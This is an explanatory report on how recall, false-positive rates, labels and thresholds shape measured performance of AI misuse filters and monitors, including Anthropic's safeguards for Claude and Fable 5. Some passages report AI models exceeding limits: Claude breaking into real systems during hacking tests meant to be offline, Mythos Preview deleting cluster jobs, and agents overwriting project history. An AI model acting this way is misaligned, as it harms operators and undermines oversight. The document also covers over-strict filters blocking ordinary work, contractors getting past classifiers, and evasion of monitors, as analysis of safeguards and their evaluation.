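The rate for the 62 transcripts also depends on the unit. There was about one for every two million exchanges, but a transcript can contain many exchanges. If the average were ten, the rate would be one in about 215,000 transcripts. If each of the 62 came from a different contractor, the rate would be one in about 800 people.

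How much the search proves depends on Sonnet 5's recall at this task. If there were k harmful conversations and the model catches each one independently with probability r, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − r)^k. The table gives the largest k for which that chance is at least 5%, assuming staff would have recognized any harmful conversation the model flagged.

| Recall of the search | Harmful conversations that could have gone unnoticed |
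|---|---|
| 87% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |

Even with poor recall, this is far stronger evidence than a random sample would give. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing harmful, there could still have been as many as 133,000 harmful ones among the 133 million. Having a model read everything and people read what it flags is probably the only practical way to check this much traffic.

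The calculation assumes that the model has some chance of noticing each harmful conversation. That chance could be close to zero if a contractor disguised the subject. Sonnet 5 also read only what people typed, so it could miss conversations in which a harmless-looking question drew a dangerous answer.

The red-teaming transcripts are a greater weakness. Anthropic itself said a red-teaming role was a likely way in for someone with bad intentions, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, while reading all the flagged transcripts from everyone else. Even if a random sample of 30 contained nothing of real concern, about 34 of the 378 could still be of real concern. Reading all 378 would have been little extra work, but it might not have shown whether anyone had bad intentions, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for weapons instructions, and a tester's transcript could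 be identical to one from a person who meant to use the answers.

Anthropic's point about short conversations is somewhat persuasive, since most harmful projects would take many exchanges. But in discussing the company's wider assessment of biological risk, thezvi argues that a single exchange could substantially help someone stuck on a particular step. That seems right for a trained biologist and less so for a beginner, and we can't tell from the length of a transcript which of them the user was.

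So the review makes widespread, undisguised misuse by ordinary contractors very unlikely, but it can't rule out all misuse. It also doesn't measure how well the classifiers work, since they never ran on this traffic, and the recall figures Anthropic had published for them are as accurate as before. But Anthropic's February report had left out the human feedback platforms, and the company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low.

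Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. It had already learned of another on the same platforms. According to The Next Web, an outsider told the company in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of those models, Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers that block answers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

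## Who decides which outputs were harmful

When Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations for misuse, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the ones that looked harmful and staff decided whether it was right. Every recall or precision figure depends on reference labels like the staff's decisions, and a wrong label can make a correct flag count as a false alarm or a miss count as a correct pass.

Reference labels usually come from expert reviewers, crowd workers (people who label items online for pay) or another AI model. Models are the cheapest option, and developers rely on them heavily. Anthropic, for example, has its models grade Claude's answers in tests of its usage policy and uses human review as an additional check.

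Some evaluators avoid having to judge which outputs were harmful by using examples written for the test. A researcher who asks a model to write a question about building a nuclear weapon knows in advance how to label it. Anthropic tested a nuclear-weapons classifier on synthetic exchanges and reported a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and 96.2% of verdicts correct overall. Those figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the exchanges were harmful. Evaluators don't know the purpose of real users' questions, and an engineering student's question may look much like a weapon designer's.

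### How often labellers disagree

In two recent projects, pairs of people disagreed on about one item in seven. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators labeled each of 27,819 items as allow, warn, review or refuse, and agreed on 85.5%. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 85% of 158 outputs from AI agents operating a phone. The paper calls both reviewers experts, but they worked in product operations at internet companies.

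Raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly everything is harmless. Two people who each mark a random 5% of items as harmful will agree on about 90.5% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the phone agents, kappa was 0.75.

Expertise improves agreement somewhat. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) had experts and crowd workers label the same kind of material, and kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.63 among the experts and 0.54 among the crowd workers. But experts can also disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists reached no reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, because they had different ideas of good care. In such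 cases, a majority vote would produce a label without resolving the disagreement.

Answers seem harder to label than questions. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set labeled by a model, had ten crowd workers check each sampled item against the rule it might break. Individual workers agreed with the model's label on 88.1% of the plain questions but only 72.6% of the answers. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors, agreement was also slightly lower on long conversations than on single exchanges, probably because it is unclear when a long conversation becomes harmful.

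Models also disagree with each other on safety labels, though probably less often than people do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and that models from the same family also disagreed. The paper cites earlier research in which people disagreed more than models did.

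How much AI models agree on which requests are safe depends heavily on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models, most of them small or fairly old, to sort requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Each model rated fewer than 10% of the requests about violence and crime as safe. For requests about regulated advice and automated decisions, the share rated safe ranged from 13% for Google's Gemma, which mostly chose "dual-use", to 81% for Meta's Llama.

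A model's verdict on an answer can also change with the language the answer is written in. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated a set of answers into five languages and had each model judge every version. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched across languages about 80% of the time. GPT-4o Mini's matched 100% of the time, evidently because it gave every answer the same verdict, so its consistency doesn't show that it judged well.

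### Where the policy draws the line

Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions rather than the labellers. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them from published policies such as OpenAI's and Meta's. Any two sets of labels differed on at most 2% of conversations for hate speech, but on 20.9% to 58.7% for non-violent crime, because a short definition doesn't specify whether the category covers offences such as copyright infringement. Two vendors could therefore both report 90% recall on "non-violent crime" while disagreeing about whether half the conversations belong in that category.

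Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, propose a much longer rulebook for each category, with boundary cases and worked examples. The harassment rulebook is over 300 lines long. Three people using the rulebook for non-violent crime did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three leading models using the same rulebook did not all agree on 84. People often assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category instead of judging it against the one they were given. On harassment, the models were only slightly more consistent than the people, with disagreements on 38 conversations per 1,000 for the models and 43 for the people.

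The long rulebooks usefully make labels repeatable, but they don't make Cisco's definition of harmful output the right one. Another company could write an equally thorough rulebook and get equally consistent labels that differ from Cisco's.

A policy also has to specify whether it covers the request or the answer. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the request was harmful but the answer wasn't. A monitor that looks for abusive users should flag that conversation, while a filter on answers should let it pass. Berlin and Swanda give each conversation two separate labels for this reason. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends the same separation and advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start.

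Evaluators sometimes leave out borderline items. The benchmark behind *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the research group CeSIA, has 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful. Its score excludes the borderline third to keep ambiguity out of the ranking. The table shows how much this choice could matter for a hypothetical filter that flags 95% of the harmful prompts, 50% of the borderline ones and 2% of the benign ones.

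| Treatment of borderline prompts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 95% | 2% |
| Counted as harmful | 73% | 2% |
| Counted as harmless | 95% | 26% |

Leaving out borderline requests is reasonable for comparing products on clear cases. But a deployed filter has to block or pass every borderline request, and the first row doesn't show which it will do.

### How wrong a model judge can be

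Researchers usually check a model judge by having people label a sample of the same items. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people labelled 314 answers harmless and 186 harmful. The judge had wrongly marked 43 of the harmless answers as unsafe (13.7%) and missed three of the harmful ones (1.6%). The paper reports a lower miss rate because it divides the three misses by all 500 answers. In all 43 false alarms, the tested model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, so the judge was apparently reacting to the topic.

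The error rate also depends on who checks the verdicts. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people each reviewed 76 answers that a judge had called unsafe. They overturned 5, 7 and 15 of the verdicts, so the judge's error rate was 7% according to one reviewer and 20% according to another. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) used a vote of five models, which matched the majority of three people on harmfulness in 89.6% of cases. It attributes only about an eighth of the disagreements it analysed to plain model error, and most of the rest to borderline severity or cultural context.

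*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that attacks had drawn from open models, and the judges' average accuracy was about 57%, little better than guessing. Having the judges vote wouldn't have solved this, because on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request they handled best raised the average to 70%, but selecting the easiest questions will raise almost any score.

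These judges are older, and newer models are probably better. Judges also sometimes miss harmful outputs, as well as flagging harmless ones. The automated grader in FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreaks, for example, missed 23.6% of successful attacks.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic's safeguards researchers published a detection figure that depends entirely on a model's labels. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude classifies each conversation right after answering. The system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

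A separate monitor would have to read the whole conversation. Claude has just processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory, so it only needs to read the new instruction and write a few words. The added computation is under 2%, according to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026).

Claude was trained to imitate assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote using the full safety rules. A second round of training rewarded Claude for correct format and classification, and for giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. Users don't see the assessments. Every night the system groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several serious flags go to the safety team. The method did poorly as a live filter, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who can see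 what gets blocked can keep rewording it.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier gives high priority, at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues state this comparison clearly, but 凤凰网 reported that self-assessment catches 78% of potential violations. That is a different claim, because the 78% measures agreement with another model.

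Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 800, or 624. It may have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall is between 62% and 82%. Anthropic's test would count any of the 200 it flagged as false positives, and if harm is rare, they could easily fit within the 1% false positive rate.

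The lower end seems more likely, because a model that learns from a stronger one also tends to miss the same cases. If the stronger classifier also raises false alarms, the range gets much wider. Suppose it flags another 800 conversations that are harmless. Self-assessment then matches 1,248 of the 1,600 flags, and its true recall could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The 94% has the same limitation, because the stronger classifier also determined which conversations were high priority.

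A 1% false positive rate also produces many flags. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others, so only 7% of self-assessment's flags would match the stronger classifier's. The priority scores and nightly grouping help make such a list usable.

Other results depend less on the exact percentage. Across four model sizes, the share caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of hacking or fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as much of the kind they had removed. Both results suggest that self-assessment draws on the model's general understanding, though a judge's labels may have determined what counted as caught in these tests too.

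The best evidence for the monitor is probably what it has found in use. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it led to the discovery that a single business customer had committed over 100,000 violations involving child abuse. Such finds show that the monitor is useful whatever its true recall, but not that it detects harm the stronger classifier can't, because that classifier may never have been run on those conversations.

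### Label errors when harm is rare

A small rate of label errors can badly distort a recall figure when harmful items are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 items are harmful, and all of them are labeled correctly, but 1% of the harmless items are wrongly labeled harmful. Then 10,990 items are labeled harmful, 9,990 of them by mistake. A perfect filter would flag only the 1,000 that are actually harmful, so its measured recall would be about 9%.

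| | Perfect filter | Filter that copies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 1,000 | 10,990 |
| Recall according to the labels | 9% | 100% |
| True recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 9% |

The filter that repeats every labelling mistake looks flawless, although 91% of its flags are false alarms.

A perfect filter's apparent recall always equals the precision of the labels, so it falls as harm gets rarer. With the same 1% error, it would be 99% on a test set that is half harmful, 92% where a tenth of the items are harmful and 50% where one in 100 is. This is a good argument for test sets with many harmful examples, even though they don't resemble real traffic. With the judge from *SARSteer*, which wrongly marked 13.7% of harmless answers, a perfect filter's apparent recall on the million items would be under 1%. (That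 judge would probably do better on ordinary conversations than on answers to harmful requests.)

Labeling harmful outputs as harmless distorts a filter's scores less than labeling harmless outputs as harmful. If the labels miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and make no other mistakes, a perfect filter still has a measured recall of 100%, and its measured precision falls only to 90%.

The usual remedy is to have a second labeller check everything the first called harmful. If the second also wrongly marks 1% of harmless items, and does so independently, about 100 of the 9,990 mistakes remain and the perfect filter's apparent recall rises to 91%. But labellers tend to make the same mistakes. Berlin and Swanda use models from different vendors to look for gaps in their rulebooks because models from the same family share biases.

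### Checking only what the system flagged

Even with perfect labels, the measured catch rate is misleading if the evaluator labels mostly flagged outputs. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors may confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but they are reluctant to perform one on a patient whose first test was negative, so the count leaves out most of the ill patients the test missed.

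Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and a test has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. Every patient with a positive result has a biopsy, but only 5% of the others do.

| | All patients | Patients who had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 60 | 60 |
| Ill, negative test | 40 | 2 |
| Healthy, positive test | 495 | 495 |
| Healthy, negative test | 9,405 | 470 |
| Recall | 60% | 97% |
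| False positive rate | 5% | 51% |

Someone who studied only the biopsies would think the test misses almost nothing and raises far too many false alarms. If doctors picked the 5% at random, a statistician could correct for this by counting each of those patients 20 times. If they picked the patients who seemed most ill, no such simple correction would be possible.

This bias also affects *A Coin Flip for Safety*. To save labour, the researchers ran a judge called StrongREJECT on all the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged. They found 22% of the flagged answers harmful, so the judge's precision was poor, but nobody knows how many harmful answers it missed. The paper corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by a judge's precision, which removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones the judge missed.

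The selection also makes the other judges look worse than they would on a full set of answers. StrongREJECT had already wrongly marked every harmless answer in the data as harmful, and most of the easy ones, such as plain refusals, were missing. The 57% therefore measures performance on hard cases. It is still worrying, because hard cases largely determine whether a new attack seems to work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed these in August only because they were gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident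 among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four serious incidents and no others. Claude didn't review the other 98% of transcripts, so the search would have missed any incident that the first stage didn't flag. Finding the four again is some reassurance, but a search that catches only 47% of serious incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and staff already knew what those four looked like.

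### Imperfect labels for comparing versions

Developers often don't need the true recall, only whether this month's filter is better than last month's. Imperfect labels are often good enough for that comparison if the same labels score both versions, because the same mistakes affect both. With the labels from the million-item example, a filter with a true recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05% would appear to have a recall of 7.3%. Raising its true recall to 90% would raise the apparent figure to 8.2%. The measured improvement is less than one percentage point, but the better version still scores higher.

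The reply fails if the new version also raises more false alarms. Of the items labeled harmful here, 91% are actually harmless, and flagging one of them still counts as a catch. If true recall stays at 80% but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 10%, apparent recall doubles from 8.2% to 16.4%.

A judge's accuracy can also differ between chatbots, or between versions of the same one. The judge in *SARSteer* tended to mark a refusal as unsafe when an explanation followed it. If an update made the chatbot explain its refusals more fully, that judge would report more harmful answers even if the chatbot gave no more than before. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right about as few as 45% of a Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and as many as 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

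A system trained on the same kind of labels as the test uses has an advantage over one that wasn't. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, detects 93.1% of harmful stretches of agent activity. A monitor that uses the model Kimi K3 to read text detects 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. The probe was trained on over a million labelled examples from vendors and automated red-teaming. If the test labels came from the same sources, part of the 20-point gap may exist because the probe learned to predict how those sources label activity. That would help a company that defines misuse the same way, but might not help one with a different policy.

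Finally, a filter that becomes better than the labeller is marked down when the labels stay fixed. If the reference model that produced the labels finds 80% of the harmful outputs and a new filter finds all of them, the other 20% count as false alarms. An older filter that misses the same outputs as the reference model avoids these false alarms and so scores better. The developer can check for this by having people read a sample of the outputs on which the new filter and the labels disagree, which takes far less work than relabelling the whole test set.

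## Where the alarm threshold is set

Even when everyone accepts the labels, the same filter can have many recall figures, because its developer can change the threshold, the score above which it flags an item. The table shows an invented filter that scored each of 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations from 0 to 1.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
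| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15 | 75 | 17% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 7 | 1,500 | 0.5% |
| Below 0.1 | 3 | 8,000 | 0.04% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the filter flags only the conversations in the top row. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds those in the second row, and so on.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.05% | 89% |
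| 0.7 | 65% | 0.25% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 20% | 5% |

Depending on the threshold, the filter's developer could truthfully advertise that it detects 97% of harmful conversations, that 89% of its flags are right, or that it wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 2,000. No threshold gives a recall of 97% together with either of the other two figures, so an advertisement that combined them would misdescribe the filter.

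### Curves, and the area under them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. If harmful conversations were ten times rarer, the invented filter's ROC curve would stay the same, but its precision at a threshold of 0.3 would fall from 15% to under 2%. The precision-recall curve is therefore better for predicting how much of the reviewers' time false alarms will take, as long as the test has the same base rate as the product.

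Researchers often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The next table compares the invented filter with a second one.

| False positive rate | Recall, first filter | Recall, second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.25% | 65% | 20% |
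| 1% | 80% | 60% |
| 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 97% | 100% |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.97** | **0.98** |

The second filter has the larger area under its curve, but at a false positive rate of 0.05% it catches an eighth as much as the first. False positive rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the curve's width, so a filter's performance there can change the area by at most 0.01. About four-fifths of the area comes from false positive rates above 20%, which hardly any product could tolerate. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, even a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms a day.

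It is more useful to choose a false positive rate that is acceptable for the product and report the recall at that rate. Zhang and colleagues did this for Claude's self-assessment at 1%, and Alfano and colleagues did it for their probe at 5% of benign sessions. Readers comparing results still have to check that the rates match, since moving from 1% to 5% raises the first invented filter's recall from 80% to 90%. The 0.05% in the table comes from only five conversations, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02% to 0.12%.

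### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

The curves show which combinations of errors are possible. To choose among them, the developer has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, C_miss the cost of missing a harmful one, and C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging the conversation has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless. Letting it pass has an average cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

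p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any conversation that is more than 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, likely to be harmful. In the first table, the share of harmful conversations is above this cut-off in every row down to a score of 0.3, so 0.3 is the right threshold, even though 85% of the flags will be wrong. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 99, the errors add up to 1,490 at this threshold, compared with 2,080 at 0.5 and 2,297 at 0.1. If a miss were only nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be 10% and the best threshold would be 0.5.

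The rule applies to probabilities, and a filter's raw scores often aren't probabilities. In this example, an output that scores between 0.3 and 0.5 has a 2.4% probability of being harmful. If harm were ten times rarer, that probability would fall to about 0.25%, which is below the 1% cut-off, and the best threshold would rise to 0.5. Two customers with the same filter and the same costs may therefore need different thresholds if harm is rarer for one than for the other, and a vendor's default may suit neither.

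False alarms and misses also harm different people. A filter's false alarms mostly burden users, and a monitor's mostly burden reviewers. Misses mostly hurt victims, who may never have used the product. The developer chooses the threshold but is harmed by these errors only when they lead to lost customers, lawsuits or government action. Annoyed customers complain quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models said its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its filters. A victim of fraud, however, may never learn that a chatbot helped the fraudster, so a developer that considers only its own losses will often be too lenient.

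### A second look at the flags

Developers can soften the trade-off by having a slower, more careful model check whatever a fast first stage flags. An item then counts as flagged only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

recall = r₁ × r₂  and  false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here r₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the items that reach it. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed.

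Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, filters risky actions in two stages. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the filter. In the first stage, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second stage.

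| | False positive rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The false positive rate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The interval for the 17% miss rate is much wider, about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Its interval, about 2% to 17%, overlaps with the interval for the 17%, but this doesn't mean that the increase could be chance, because both rates come from the same actions and the second stage can only add misses. Anthropic also tuned the first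 stage on these 52 actions, so the 6.6% probably understates how often it misses other overeager actions.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how common overeager actions are. If they make up one in 1,000, then in a million actions the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about 100 more overeager actions. That is roughly 780 false alarms prevented for each extra miss, so the second stage is worth having if a miss is less than 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

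False alarms in auto mode do more harm as they accumulate. A single one usually does very little, because the agent learns why the filter blocked the action and tries another way. Deleting a production database is surely worse than 780 such retries, which seems to favour the first stage alone. But auto mode stops and turns to the user after 20 blocks in a session. At the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5%, harmless work alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Users interrupted that often may turn the checks off, and then the filter catches nothing. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip approvals, and still advises careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

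Lowering the second stage's threshold might not help much either. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the filter's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

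Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the filter with human approval. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers got one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that frequent harmless prompts wear down people's attention. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user.

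The announcement gives no false positive rate for the 89% or for its other main result, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic had given the filter more information about the user's files and settings, so the filter may well have become better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. But it may also simply have become stricter, and we can't tell which without false positive rates from before and after the change.

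The announcement doesn't give a false positive rate. Its closest figure comes from Gusto, a customer, which saw at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the filter is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The evidence is weak because the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. At the March rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of a block.

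### Four out of five planted cases

Much less evidence supports the second stage of Anthropic's monitor of its own staff's use of Claude. The first stage flags about 1% of ordinary traffic, and the second stage removes 95% of those flags. To test the second stage, Anthropic planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in one day's traffic. The second stage surfaced four of them.

The second stage kept four of the five real cases. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 28% to 99%, so the result is consistent with losing anywhere from one real case in 100 to seven in ten. Five cases are still enough to show that the second stage isn't discarding flags at random, since a random process that kept 5% of flags would keep at least four of the five only about three times in 100,000.

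On two occasions, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitor's first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't surface them, probably because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic would have liked to see them. The company also changes the second stage's filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, so a recall figure from April may not describe the monitor in May.

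The detection rates that Anthropic reported for this monitor, such as 87% on its hardest standard test, cover only the first stage. If the second stage keeps 80% of the real cases that the first stage flags, the two stages together would catch about 70%.

In practice, staff time sets the final threshold. Summaries of only about 30 transcripts a week reach a researcher. If traffic doubled and the number of summaries stayed the same, a transcript would have to look more alarming to be included, and recall could fall without anyone changing the filter.

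### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the filters conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Users began complaining almost at once. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*, reported that some of the blocked requests were comically harmless. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, described asking Fable to help rewrite salmon, a widely used genomics program, in another programming language. Patro had done similar rewrites with earlier Claude models, but Fable's filter flagged the request immediately. The task was ordinary programming, so the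 filter was probably reacting to the software's biological subject.

Both sides can be right, because the 5% is an average over everyone. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions involve biology, chemistry or computer security, and the filters reroute 36 of those and 10 of the other 960. The overall rate is 4.6%, in line with the advertised 5%, but people working in those fields are rerouted away from Fable in 90% of their sessions.

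Independent tests of Fable 5 suggest how much the filtering rate varies with the subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in testing affected by the filters. If the whole drop came from blocked questions that counted as wrong, the filters blocked about 40% of the test. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the rerouted ones, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the filters rerouted about 15% of the tasks.

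A fourth filter, aimed at people using Claude to develop competing AI models, would affect an even smaller share of traffic on average. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected traffic, the filter would affect at least 30% of what they sent. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share.

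This filter was also meant to be invisible. It would have made Claude's answers less effective without telling the user, so users couldn't have reported its false alarms. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized for making the wrong trade-off and said it would make the filter visible, according to Fortune (2026). It also said users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

### Errors that the company intended

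Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a filter blocks a harmless question in this margin, the user considers it a mistake, but Anthropic considers the filter to be working as designed.

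The cost rule supports a wide margin if a miss could be catastrophic. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any question with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and very few questions about viruses are below that. Anthropic hasn't published a ratio, but it has said that its alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the biology filter. Biologists would still have had to wait, and everyone else would have gone without a better model in the meantime. This is a good argument for launching with a strict filter, but it doesn't make the 5% any more informative for a biologist deciding whether to pay for Fable.

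Three days after the launch, a miss hurt Anthropic itself. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for almost three weeks, until 1 July. The miss probably harmed nobody else. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything the researchers reported, and the behaviour fell within the safety margin.

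Anthropic responded by training a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is recall on a single known technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more.

### Fewer interventions since August

In August, after rewriting the rules for its biology filter and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related reroutings in its tests. It did not report the share of harmful requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says it verified that the filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but raising the threshold alone could also produce a drop that large. The retraining probably did improve the filter, but to show this, Anthropic would have to publish recall for the old and new filters on the same harmful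 requests.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, instead describes the 85% as a reduction in how often the filter fires on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The two versions are not equivalent. If 900 of 1,000 reroutings had been for such questions and 100 for research, cutting the 900 by 85% would leave 235 reroutings, an overall fall of 76.5%.

The September announcement says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. Another passage describes this as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filter was supposed to prevent. Blocking such a request was correct under the old policy but would now be a false positive. The announcement doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from this change.

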